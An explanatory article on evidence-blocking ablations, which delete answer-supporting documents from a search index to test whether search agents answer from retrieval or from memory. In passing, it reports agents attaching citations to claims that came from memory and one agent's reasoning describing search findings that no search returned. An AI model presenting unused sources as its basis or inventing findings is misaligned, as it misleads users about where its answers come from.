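# Evidence-blocking ablations: removing answer-supporting documents to test whether a search agent's answers depend on retrieval

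## Search agents and the two places an answer can come from

An evidence-blocking ablation tests whether a search agent's correct answers depend on what it retrieves, or whether the model could have produced them anyway. A search agent is a language model that looks things up before it answers. In machine learning, an ablation removes one part of a system to see what depended on it. Here, the experimenter deletes the documents that support the correct answer from the collection the agent searches, leaves the search tool working, and counts how often the agent still answers correctly.

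### The search loop

In a search agent, a model receives a question and writes a search query. A search tool matches the query against an index, the searchable store of documents, and returns a ranked list of the closest matches, usually as short extracts. After reading them, the model decides whether to open one document in full, write another query, or answer. What it has read stays in its context, the text used as input for its next step, so a name found in the third search can become the query in the fourth.

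Search agents differ in their tools and limits. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents a tool that returns five results per query, each cut to its first 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A variant added a second tool that opens whole documents. With both tools, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, although it opened fewer than two documents per question on average. The agents in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), the paper with the main blocking experiment, are limited to 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of context. An agent that reaches either limit is prompted to give a final answer from what it has gathered.

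Models also differ in how much they search. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 averaged more than 20 queries per question. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, averaged fewer than one, so it answered some questions without searching, even though it was prompted to use the search tool.

### Memory, documents and confirmation

An answer given without a search comes from parametric memory, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights alone. Some papers call it intrinsic knowledge. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store a great deal of factual content in a form nobody can read directly. Researchers estimate parametric memory with a closed-book test, in which the model gets the question but no tools or documents.

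A model with a search tool can still answer from memory. Suppose an agent is asked which architect designed the Harrowmere town library, an invented building that later became a brewery, and it correctly answers "Ines Toller". The agent may have learned the name from a profile of Toller in its training text and given it even though its searches found nothing useful. Or it may have had nothing in its weights connecting Toller with Harrowmere, and searched for breweries in former libraries until it found a town council page that named the architect. It may also have recalled the name first, searched for "Ines Toller Harrowmere library", and used the council page only to confirm it.

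The reader and the confirmer give the same answer and link to the same council page. Their search logs differ, because the confirmer's query contains the name before it has appeared in any document. Their answers would probably also differ if the council page did not exist, because the reader would have no basis for an answer, while the confirmer might well still answer "Ines Toller".

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that current agents use the web largely to verify guesses they could already make. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model of that name, similarly attributes a weak result on open-ended research questions to the model's tendency to rely on its internal knowledge when it should have searched more widely.

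### What a reader takes from a list of sources

People who see links under an answer tend to assume the answer came from the linked pages. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight users of AI chatbots, several of whom took sources as a sign that the system had gathered evidence. One said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". In the study's survey of 1,000 American users, only 14 said they always verify a chatbot's responses.

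People may check citations less often than they report. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants put their own questions to a chatbot and rated how much they trusted the replies. They trusted replies with citations more than replies without, even when the experimenters had attached random links from other people's questions, though they trusted replies with random links less than those with relevant ones. Participants checked the citations on 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%.

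Checking the link would not settle the matter anyway, because it tests only whether the page supports the claim. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) distinguishes a correct citation, where the passage supports the claim, from a faithful one, where the passage also had a causal influence on the claim. The confirmer's link to the council page is correct. Whether it is faithful is arguable, because the page did not supply the name but might have changed the answer if it had named someone else.

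Abbas and colleagues looked for claims that came from memory by altering facts in the passages they gave to six models and checking for answers that kept the original value. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the testable claims came from memory, depending on the model. In the four larger models, between 89% and 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same rate as claims that did come from the passages. The models read a fixed handful of passages and did no searching, so the percentages do not carry over to search agents. The citation finding is more worrying, because readers have no outward sign of which claims came from memory.

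Training a model to search does not seem to make its citations more reliable. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words of a model's own answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asked the question again. The citation moved to the altered passage about one time in seven on two of their three Wikipedia-based question sets, and about one time in eleven on the third. Three agents trained from the same base model to search did no better, and they too were tested on fixed passages. The passage that supported the claim stayed available throughout, so a moved citation does not prove that the answer came from memory.

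### BrowseComp and its scores

For researchers, the problem appears in benchmark scores. BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, is a set of 1,266 questions for testing agents that browse the web. A typical question gives several obscure clues, and the agent has to find the one thing that fits them all. In one example, the answer is the title of a publication from before June 2023 that touches on cultural traditions, science and cooking and has three authors, including a former assistant professor in West Bengal and someone with a doctorate. According to the Chen and colleagues project page, a person with a search engine could need more than two hours to answer a question like this. But the answers are short, and anyone who has the reference answer can mark a response in seconds.

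In practice, another language model, called the judge model, grades each response using the question and the reference answer. It is instructed to extract the final answer from the response, or "None" if there isn't one, and to decide only whether it matches the reference. It may accept a different date format or a small numerical difference, but it must not try to solve the problem itself. An abstention, a response that declines to give an answer, therefore scores zero, just like a wrong answer.

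The choice of judge slightly changes the scores. Chen and colleagues scored one set of GPT-5 answers at 70.1% with GPT-4.1 as judge and 71.7% with Qwen3-32B. Checking whether the response contained the reference answer word for word gave 65.2%, and on inspection the judge models handled differences in format better. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) follows the official protocol, which uses Qwen3-32B as judge, while *LiveBrowseComp* uses GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. A gap of a point or two between papers may therefore be due only to their use of different judges.

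The number of attempts the agent gets matters far more. Models sample their output with some randomness, so the same agent can fail a question once and solve it the next time. *LiveBrowseComp* runs each question four times and reports both average accuracy (avg@4), the share of all attempts that succeed, and pass@4, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of the four attempts. If each attempt at a question succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of four succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. On questions where *p* = 0.2, a model would therefore score 20% on average accuracy and 59% on pass@4. When the model has no tools, pass@4 is a fair measure of what it can answer at all, but a poor measure of what it can answer reliably.

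A model's BrowseComp score with search tools combines what it already knows with what it can find, and the mix can differ greatly between models with similar scores. Adding up the figures in *LiveBrowseComp* gives a pass@4 with search of 73.0% for MiniMax M2.5 and 69.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their average accuracies are one point apart, with DeepSeek ahead, so they would look equally good at search on a leaderboard. But closed-book, MiniMax M2.5 gets 44.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only 20.4%, so search adds 28.5 points for MiniMax and 49.4 for DeepSeek.

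Memory does not contribute this much for every model. Chen and colleagues measured single-attempt accuracy without a search tool at 26.2% for GPT-5 and 19.5% for o3, but 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.7% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. They suspect that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp itself. *LiveBrowseComp* counters that a model with broad enough knowledge could answer such questions without having seen them. Either way, the answer is already in the model's weights before the search begins. *DeepStress* (2026), a study of agents fed unreliable documents, found that its own models scored near zero on BrowseComp questions without documents. The same models answered many questions closed-book from HotpotQA, an older set built on Wikipedia. The paper concludes that nobody should use HotpotQA to evaluate search agents without a closed-book baseline. The same advice seems sound for BrowseComp,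 given how much closed-book scores vary between models.

### BrowseComp-Plus: a library with labels

BrowseComp supplies questions and answers but no documents. An agent tested on it searches the live web, which changes from week to week, through commercial services that do not disclose how they rank pages. BrowseComp-Plus replaces the web with a fixed library of 100,195 documents and keeps 830 of the original questions. Chen and colleagues built it to compare agents and search tools under equal conditions, but it also has the labels that a blocking experiment needs.

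The builders gave o3 each question with its correct answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. It failed for 124 questions, and for another 137 at least one page could not be downloaded, which left 1,005. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the results. They marked the passage that justified each clue and judged whether the documents together would let a person answer the whole question. Where the documents fell short, the students searched for at least 20 more minutes before giving up. After this check, 830 questions remained. The discarded questions included some that depended on distances in Google Maps and some with more than one valid answer. In spot checks, the annotators agreed on more than 80% of the sampled cases.

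An evidence document is one that a person would need to answer the question, whether or not it states the answer. A gold document is an evidence document that also contains the final answer, explicitly or in substance. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published and the answer is 7, a personal web page listing seven papers is gold even if the digit appears nowhere on it. In the publication example, the staff page of the assistant professor in West Bengal is evidence, and the publication itself is gold. On average, a question has 6.1 evidence documents and 2.9 gold documents.

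A library made only of useful documents would be too easy to search, so the builders added hard negatives, which are documents that look relevant to a question but are not labeled as supporting its answer. They used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to split each question into about seven simpler queries, then sent each query to Google and downloaded up to 100 results. For the publication question, one of these queries was about which research publications mention cultural traditions, and the results include a page about a journal of cross-cultural psychology. Each question has about 76 hard negatives on average.

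The builders ran two checks on whether this library can stand in for the web. First, they gave GPT-4.1 all the labelled supporting documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly, against 3.9% with no documents. Annotators reviewed the remaining cases and confirmed that the documents contained what was needed, so the labelled documents are sufficient. Second, the builders enlarged the library to nearly 9.8 million documents and found that their conclusions about which agents and search tools did better still held. This second check is weaker because the two agents they ran on the larger library were both poor searchers that made fewer than two queries per question.

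An experimenter cannot remove all the evidence for an answer from the live web. Known addresses can be filtered out of the search results, but copies and paraphrases of the same facts remain on unlisted pages, and new ones appear while the experiment runs. BrowseComp-Plus provides a finite set of files with the supporting documents labeled, so the experimenter can leave those documents out when building the index. Every agent then searches the same reduced library with the same tool. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some supporting documents when labeling. *LiveBrowseComp* used the library this way, and every agent it tested scored lower with the reduced index than the same model did with no search tool.

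## What is removed and what is left in place

An evidence-blocking ablation runs the same agent on the same questions twice, once with the supporting documents in the index and once without them.

### Deleting the evidence

The experimenter uses the labels to list every document that supports an answer. In BrowseComp-Plus, these include both evidence and gold documents. Deleting only the gold documents would remove the pages that state the answer but leave the pages that lead toward it. Suppose a local history page reports that the Harrowmere brewery used to be a library, while only the town council page names the architect. If the experimenter removes only the council page, the agent can still identify the building and may then produce the architect's name from memory.

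Next, the experimenter builds a new index from the remaining documents. *LiveBrowseComp* uses a dense index, in which an embedding model turns each document into a vector (a long list of numbers) and a search returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. For BrowseComp-Plus, the experimenter deletes at most about 5,100 documents, or 5% of the library.

Experimenters can also leave the index alone and filter each list of results. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) did this in *Search Engines Never Say No*, using an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. Whenever the agent searched, their filter dropped every passage from the articles that support the current question, about 30 passages in all, along with any other passage containing the answer. The tool then refilled the list to its usual length so that the agent could not infer the deletion from a short list. This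 filter hides only the current question's documents. A single rebuilt index lacks the evidence for every question, so a page that supports one answer and serves as a distractor for another question disappears for both.

Experimenters need to check that the documents are gone before the agent runs. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant that groups can host themselves, includes a test of 50 questions, each about a single paper. The assistant answers them once with its normal collection and once with a copy that lacks the 49 source papers. Before every run, the developers confirm that these papers are present in the first collection and absent from the second, since a paper left in by accident would make its question answerable. This check covers only the 49 source papers, not other documents in the collection.

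Chandradevan and colleagues also kept a question only if their search tool could find its supporting passages in the full index and no other passage in the top 50 contained the answer after the deletion. The first requirement matters because deleting a document that the agent could never have found will not change its answer. These checks left 257 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 783 from HotpotQA, of which they used 300.

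### Running and scoring the agent

The agent then attempts the questions with the same model, prompt, tools and limits in both conditions. *LiveBrowseComp* also restricts other routes to the evidence by switching off Google Scholar and Google Maps and forbidding the agents to access the internet through their Python tool.

Random sampling can make two runs differ even on the same index, which is one reason to run each question several times. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), which measures the effect of single documents, turns sampling off instead. A language model's output can still vary between runs with sampling off.

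Scoring should separate correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, because studies use the same deletion for different purposes. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages for 400 questions per dataset to test whether its systems would refuse to answer, as they should without the evidence. It calls a correct answer after the deletion a "gold leak", which is the main result in an evidence-blocking ablation.

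### What else changes

The search tool still returns its usual number of results, so other documents move up to fill the gaps. In a dense index, the remaining documents keep their order because each score depends only on that document and the query. If the top result is removed, the old sixth result becomes the fifth.

BM25, an older method that matches keywords, gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. Deleting documents changes which words are rare, so it can change how BM25 ranks the documents that remain. When Chen and colleagues added millions of documents to their library, the share of evidence documents that BM25 placed in its top five rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because it could estimate the rarity of words better. Deleting 5% of a library should matter much less, and filtering the results of an intact index avoids the problem.

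In experiments by Chandradevan and colleagues, deleting the evidence changed the search results for 76% to 92% of queries, depending on the agent and dataset. The rest returned the same results as before. With the evidence gone, 65% of the agents' wrong answers copied a phrase from an irrelevant passage they had just read. A wrong answer under blocked search may therefore come from the passages that replaced the evidence as well as from its absence.

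The difference grows because the agent uses each set of results to write its next query. After a few searches, the blocked run may be looking into another building in another town. Blocked runs may also go on longer and hit the step limit more often, since nothing they find settles the question. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026), a study of search tools for agents, found that some conditions left more runs without an answer than others. For some conditions, it replayed the unfinished runs and made the model answer immediately, which worked about 93% of the time. An experiment that counts unfinished runs as wrong could mistake running out of steps for not knowing the answer. The forced final answer in *LiveBrowseComp* reduces this risk.

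### Closed-book, empty and random results

Several other tests also keep the supporting documents from the model, but they leave it in a different position.

| Condition | Can the model search? | What a search returns |
|---|---|---|
| Full-access search | Yes | The closest matches, which may include supporting documents |
| Blocked search | Yes | The closest matches among the remaining documents |
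| Random results | Yes | Documents with no connection to the query |
| Empty results | Yes | Nothing, or a message that the search found nothing |
| Closed-book | No | No results |

A closed-book test removes the whole search loop, and in practice the instructions change too. *LiveBrowseComp* tells most of its search agents to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. In the closed-book condition, it tells the models to commit to a candidate that fits most of the clues and to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain. A model allowed to guess will get some questions right that it would otherwise have declined to answer. Reasoning settings also differ between models, since DeepSeek-V4 answered closed-book with its extended reasoning switched off, while the Kimi models could reason at length first. The gap between closed-book and blocked scores therefore measures more than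 the effect of having a search tool. Adding the same encouragement to guess to the blocked condition would make the comparison fairer.

An agent can see that a search failed when it gets an empty list, but not when a blocked search still returns the remaining passages. Chandradevan and colleagues compared the two. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, abstained 15.2% of the time when the tool returned the remaining passages and 85.6% when it returned an empty list. The abstention rate of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rose less, from 15.6% to 25.3%, although on HotpotQA it rose from 40.7% to 71.7%.

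They also tried a message explaining that the search had found no reliable results. It had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Their average abstention rate was 1.4% with blocked search and 3.2% with the message, and they answered correctly from memory on 37% and 39% of questions respectively. For other models, the message reduced correct answers from memory as well as wrong guesses. Qwen3-32B answered 5.8% of the Natural Questions items from memory under blocked search and none after the message. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) reports similar cases in which a tool returned nothing and the model abandoned a correct answer, citing insufficient information. An empty-result test can therefore underestimate how often a model can answer from memory.

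Some search tools fall between the two conditions. The agents in *Rethinking Agentic RAG* write logical queries that specify which words a document must contain, and these queries can fail outright when the evidence is gone. On average, these agents refused to answer 82.8% of questions with missing evidence, compared with 76.7% for agents with a more conventional search tool. The paper attributes the difference to the clearer signal from a failed query. A blocking experiment with a strict search tool may therefore be partly an empty-result experiment.

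Search with the answer-supporting documents blocked still returns near misses, such as a page about a different brewery in a different former library. An agent looking for an architect might take the wrong name from that page, but it can easily dismiss a random page of earthquake records. Replacing the search results with random documents therefore shows how an agent handles useless text, but doesn't test whether it can reject a plausible wrong answer.

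### Removing a tool instead of documents

Researchers often measure how much an agent needs a tool by removing the tool and seeing how far the agent's success rate falls. Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* that this drop is hard to interpret because many tools both perform an operation and show the agent information.

Their agent answers questions about company data by writing SQL, a language for querying databases. It can see a list of business terms, but not the names of the tables and columns that hold the data. One of its tools, the translator, turns a query in business terms into SQL. The agent usually reads the table and column names off that SQL and writes the final query itself. Removing the translator therefore takes away both a way of producing SQL and the agent's only direct view of the names.

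To separate the two, Khoeurn and colleagues replaced the translator with a read-only lookup. For each business term, the lookup returns the table and column behind it, but it writes no SQL. Let *A* be the success rate with the translator, *S* the rate with the lookup, and *C* the rate with neither. Then:

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *S*) + (*S* − *C*)

The left side is the ordinary ablation effect. *A* − *S* is what the translator adds when the agent can get the same information without it, and *S* − *C* is what the information adds. The split only makes sense if the two tools show the agent the same information, so the researchers measured this. In one set of runs, the agent saw an average of 19.7 columns with either tool, including 90% of the columns it needed with the translator and 92% with the lookup.

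The experiment used 332 tasks from Spider 2.0-Lite, a public benchmark, with 135 tasks on the SQLite database system and 197 on BigQuery. It had six conditions, including lookups that showed more than the translator did, and tested three models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two sizes of Qwen3.5. (The smallest model ran only on SQLite.) Each condition that a model took part in ran three times. These are some of the main results, with success rates in percent and differences in percentage points:

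| Model and database | Translator (*A*) | Lookup (*S*) | Neither (*C*) | *A* − *C* | *A* − *S* | *S* − *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0 | 88.4 | 76.8 | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with renamed columns | 79.0 | 87.4 | 22.2 | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8 | 83.1 | 58.2 | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0 | 57.9 | 9.6 | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |

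On BigQuery, removing the translator lowered Gemini's score by only 6.6 points, which was not statistically significant. This small drop was the net result of two larger effects. The information the translator provided raised the score by 24.9 points, while having to get it through the translator lowered the score by 18.3. With only an ordinary ablation, researchers would have concluded that the tool hardly mattered. The lookup did better than the translator in all eight combinations of model and database tested, and significantly better in six.

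Much of the translator's negative effect came from its own limits. It could combine only tables with a direct link between them, and on BigQuery it failed on about one in seven of the predefined business metrics. Agents used turns on it and then wrote the query by hand. A better translator might well help. All the results also come from one agent design on one family of tasks. The results were noisy, and around a fifth of tasks changed outcome between any two runs of the unmodified agent. But the larger effects are well outside that noise, and the researchers averaged three runs per task before comparing conditions.

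The renamed databases show how much an ablation's result depends on what the model can supply by itself. With the original names, Gemini could often guess what a column was called, because the names resembled the business terms and the databases were public. Khoeurn and colleagues then replaced every table and column name with a meaningless code. Without the translator or the lookup, Gemini's success rate fell from 76.8% to 22.2%, so the translator appeared essential, although it was no better than before. Comparisons between search and closed-book scores also depend on what the model already knows.

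Blocking keeps the search operation and removes some of the information, which is the reverse of the read-only lookup. The nearest equivalent of the lookup for a search agent is to give the model all the supporting documents and no search tool. GPT-4.1's scores on BrowseComp-Plus allow a rough version of the calculation. It scored 35.4% with search, 93.5% with the documents supplied and 3.9% with neither, so the equation gives 31.5 = −58.1 + 89.6.

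Chen and colleagues report that GPT-4.1's searches found only 37% of the evidence documents on average, whereas the version without search received all of them. Most of the −58.1 difference probably comes from this missing evidence, so it does not show that searching did harm. The difference is even larger for Qwen3-32B, which scored 10.4% with search and 83.3% when given the documents.

### Earlier versions of the test

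Researchers removed evidence from question-answering systems before search agents existed. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) took tests in which a model answers a question about a passage, replaced the passages with random text, and measured how well standard models still did. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a story and fills in a missing word in the next one. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the passage and 52.5% with it, presumably because the sentence around the gap was enough.

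On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from the passage, the score for word overlap with the correct answer fell from 79.1 to 4.0. Kaushik and Lipton took this as a sign of a well-designed test. But the model still had to pick its answer from the text it was given, which now consisted of possible answers scattered among random words. The result shows that the question alone was not enough to pick out the right phrase, but it is little evidence of what the model might have recalled if it could answer freely.

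When systems began to retrieve documents and then write answers in their own words, memory became a more obvious alternative source of those answers. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced a well-known design of this kind, now usually called RAG, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. On Natural Questions, it answered 44.5% of questions correctly overall, and 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy phrases from its documents would have scored zero on those questions. However, a document can contain useful clues without stating the answer, so the 11.8% does not measure memory alone. The researchers also did not remove any documents to get this figure. They looked at the questions on which retrieval had failed, which may have been harder than the rest.

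In an experiment on the index in the same paper, Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 political offices and similar positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With a copy of Wikipedia from the matching year, the system got 70% right for 2016 and 68% for 2018. With the other year's copy, it got 12% right for 2016 and 4% for 2018. Its answers depended on the index, but the experiment changed the evidence instead of just removing it, because the wrong copy could supply a different name as well as lack the right one.

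Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) got a very different result with long answers in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They built a system that led the public leaderboard for ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. When they replaced the paragraphs it had retrieved with random ones from Wikipedia, its score for overlap with the reference answers fell only from 24.42 to 24.20.

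That measure is weak, since copying the question five times scored 20.0, but human readers hardly noticed a difference either. In one comparison they preferred the answers written with the retrieved paragraphs 40% of the time and those written with random paragraphs 33% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. When the output was made more varied, they slightly preferred the random version. One likely reason is that at least 81% of the test questions had a close paraphrase in the training data. Krishna and colleagues recommended testing with random documents in future work on long answers.

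In all these experiments, the researchers could change the passages directly because the system received them before it started to write. Nobody knows beforehand which documents a search agent will read. If an experimenter replaces one list of results, the agent can still reach a page from the original list through another query, so the experimenter has to delete that page from everything the agent might search.

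The agent can also change its behavior when it doesn't find the evidence. In tests by Chandradevan and colleagues on Natural Questions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3 searches per question when the tool began reporting that it had found nothing. Search-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to search, went from 2.9 to 4.6. Search-R1 still almost never abstained, and in 72% of its wrong answers after these reports, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned.

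## What the accuracy differences show about dependence

If removing the supporting documents lowers accuracy, some of the answers depended on them. But the size of the drop is a poor measure of how many answers search supplied, because a blocked agent can also miss questions that the model could have answered without search. A closed-book score, which measures the model's accuracy without search, helps to separate these two kinds of lost answers.

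### Splitting the drop

Let *F* be accuracy with full-access search, *B* accuracy with blocked search and *C* closed-book accuracy, all for the same model on the same questions. Subtracting *C* and adding it back gives:

*F* − *B* = (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *B*)

*F* − *C* is the net gain from working search. It is a net figure because search can lead an agent away from correct answers as well as supply them. For example, an agent might recall the right architect and then switch to a wrong one after reading a persuasive page about another building.

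*C* − *B* is the accuracy lost by searching when the supporting documents are missing. It is zero if the agent still gives all the correct answers the model would have given closed-book, and positive if fruitless searching makes it drop some of them. It can also be negative, for instance if the remaining documents contain a clue that helps the model recall an answer.

The equation is arithmetic, so it holds whatever causes the differences, but all three scores must come from the same questions and index. *LiveBrowseComp* measures the gains from tools on the live-web version of BrowseComp and the blocked scores on BrowseComp-Plus, so those gains cannot be used as *F* − *C* with the blocked scores.

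### One hundred questions

Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. It can answer 25 either from memory or by searching, 5 only from memory, and 40 only by searching. It can't answer the other 30 either way. It gets 70 right with full access and 30 right closed-book.

Blocking the evidence removes the 40 answers that only search could supply. Whether the agent keeps the other 30 depends on how it reacts when it finds no support for what it remembers. It may keep all of them, or it may abandon, say, 20 of the 25 it could have confirmed in the full index.

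| What the model can use | Questions | *F* | *C* | *B*, answers kept | *B*, 20 abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or search | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 5 |
| Memory only | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Search only | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total correct | 100 | 70 | 30 | 30 | 10 |

The drop *F* − *B* is 40 points if the agent keeps its remembered answers and 60 if it abandons 20 of them. Search supplies the same 40 answers in both cases, so *F* − *C* stays at 40 and the extra 20 points are all in *C* − *B*. Two such agents differ in how they treat a memory they cannot confirm, but someone who compared them on *F* − *B* alone would think that one got more of its information from search.

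In a real experiment, nobody sees the four groups. The totals alone do not even determine how many answers search added. Suppose *F* = 70 and *C* = 30. If all 30 closed-book successes are among the 70, search added 40 answers. If the agent got all 30 of those questions wrong when it searched, search added 70 answers and lost 30.

Matching the results question by question removes this ambiguity. For the 70 questions that the agent answered correctly with full access, the other two conditions give four possible patterns:

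| Closed-book | Blocked | Answers kept | 20 abandoned | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 40 | The documents supplied the answer |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 20 | The model could recall the answer but did not stand by it |
| Right | Right | 30 | 10 | The model could answer from memory, and the documents may have contributed too |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 | A lucky guess, a supporting document that the labels missed, or a clue in what remained |

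Even this does not separate the 25 questions that the model could answer either way from the 5 it could answer only from memory, because the model answers all 30 correctly both closed-book and with full access. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to know whether the documents would have been enough for a model that did not remember the answer.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) sorts questions in a similar way before one of its experiments. Each model answers all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions once, closed-book, and a judge labels every answer as correct, wrong or abstaining. The study leaves these screening answers out of its main comparison, which avoids a bias. Some correct answers are lucky, and the model will tend to miss those questions the next time. If an experimenter selected the correct closed-book answers and compared those same answers with a blocked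 run, blocking would look harmful even if it had no effect.

### From a lower score to a claim about retrieval

People often go straight from "accuracy fell" to "the answers came from retrieval". Written out in full, the argument has more steps:

1. The agent got more questions right with the supporting documents in the index than without them.
2. The gap is larger than random variation between runs would produce.
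3. The deletion took away support for the correct answers and changed nothing else that affects accuracy.
4. So some of the correct answers would not have been given without that support.
5. If an answer would not have been given without a document, the model got the answer from that document.
6. So the model got some of its answers from what it retrieved.

Statistical tests can show whether the gap is larger than chance. But removing documents always changes something else too, because other documents move up to fill the gaps and the agent's later queries change with them. Experimenters can check how much this matters by removing something irrelevant. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a study of questions about long illustrated documents, covered the passages that support an answer and, as a control, randomly chosen lines of the same total area. A search experiment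 could likewise delete the same number of unrelated documents. When *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors* hands evidence to a model directly, it controls for the amount of text by using a comparison set of documents that rank highly for the question but lack the answer, cut to within 10% of the length of the full evidence.

If the experiment passes these checks, it supports the fourth step, a claim of counterfactual dependence. Andreas and Guenther (2022) define one event as counterfactually dependent on another if the first would not have occurred had the second not occurred.

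The fifth step is the weak one. Suppose the confirmer, which recalled Ines Toller before it searched, names someone else when the council page is removed. Its original answer depended on the page in the counterfactual sense, even though the name came from memory. The 20 abandoned answers in the worked example are all of this kind.

The confirmer's answer may still rest on the page. Philosophers have discussed this kind of dependence in human beliefs, calling it the basing relation. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional account, on which a belief is based on a reason roughly if the person would revise or abandon it on losing the reason. A blocking experiment tests for nearly the same thing, and on this account the confirmer's answer is based on the council page. Some causal accounts would give the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The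 Epistemic Basing Relation* explains that a reason can sustain a belief without having produced it, as the page sustained the name the confirmer already had.

*F* − *B* is the number of correct answers an agent would lose if the evidence were removed, while *F* − *C* is the number the model could not have given by itself. For the agent that abandons answers, these are 60 and 40.

### When either source would have been enough

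If accuracy does not fall, the agent may still have used the documents. Suppose an agent copies a name from the council page but would have recalled it if the page had been missing. Deleting the page leaves the answer unchanged, even though the agent used the page when it was available.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes the same difficulty in David Lewis's work. In 1973 Lewis defined causal dependence much as Andreas and Guenther define counterfactual dependence, and noted that one event can cause another without it. In the standard example, two assassins aim at a dictator, and the second holds back after seeing the first shoot and kill him. The first assassin caused the death, but the dictator would have died anyway because the second would have fired. Philosophers call this preemption. It differs from symmetrical overdetermination,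 in which both assassins fire and either bullet would have been enough to kill him.

When a search agent could get an answer from either memory or search, its answer may depend on them in three ways. The agent may copy the answer from a page but would otherwise have recalled it. It may answer from memory without searching but would have searched if nothing had come to mind. Or it may both recall the answer and read it on a page, with each making it more likely to give that answer. Accuracy cannot distinguish between these cases, because in all three the answer is right with full access, right closed-book and, if the agent still gives the answer it remembers, right under blocked search.

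Lewis handled the assassins case by tracing a chain of dependence. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin having aimed, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already held back and will not fire. This chain makes the first assassin a cause. The solution does not transfer well to a language model, because the model's memory remains available throughout. If an experimenter erased the architect's name from the context just before the model answered, the weights would be unchanged, and the model might still produce the name. Lewis set symmetrical overdetermination aside as a test case because people have no clear intuitions about it. Later theories have not settled the matter either. Andreas and Guenther argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts get some of the standard cases wrong.

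In discussing the basing relation, which links a belief to the reasons it is held for, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table that would stand on either its four corner legs or a fifth leg in the center. The belief is based on both reasons as long as each causes it in the normal way. By analogy, if the retrieved documents and the model's memory both help cause an answer, it is based on both, even if either would have been enough. The model giving the same answer without the documents therefore doesn't show that the search played no part in the original answer.

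The philosopher Marshall Swain also counted a belief as based on a reason that did not cause it but would have if the actual cause had been absent. This seems too generous for search agents. An answer that came entirely from memory would count as based on a page merely because the agent would otherwise have got it from there, and a reader who follows a citation presumably wants the page to have contributed to the answer.

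Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they switch off individual components of a neural network to find out what each one does. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this method systematically misses redundant causes. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and either rock alone would break it, taking away one rock changes nothing, so a researcher who tests the rocks one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. Mueller says that researchers have observed backup components that take over when another fails, but have not yet demonstrated simultaneous redundancy in large language models. In these models, several components often each add a little to the result, so removing one has a measurable effect.

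Mueller recommends removing causes in groups, and also adding a cause where it was absent to see whether it produces the effect. An evidence-blocking ablation follows the first recommendation by removing documents in groups. According to *From Crawled to Published* (2025), BrowseComp-Plus repeats each answer in several documents, typically two and sometimes as many as ten, and any one of them is enough to answer the question. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) also treats gold documents as sufficient to derive the answer. That slightly overstates what one document provides when a question has many clues, since a page naming the architect of the Harrowmere library is enough only for an agent that has already identified the library. Even so, group removal is needed because deleting one gold document would often leave another with the same information.

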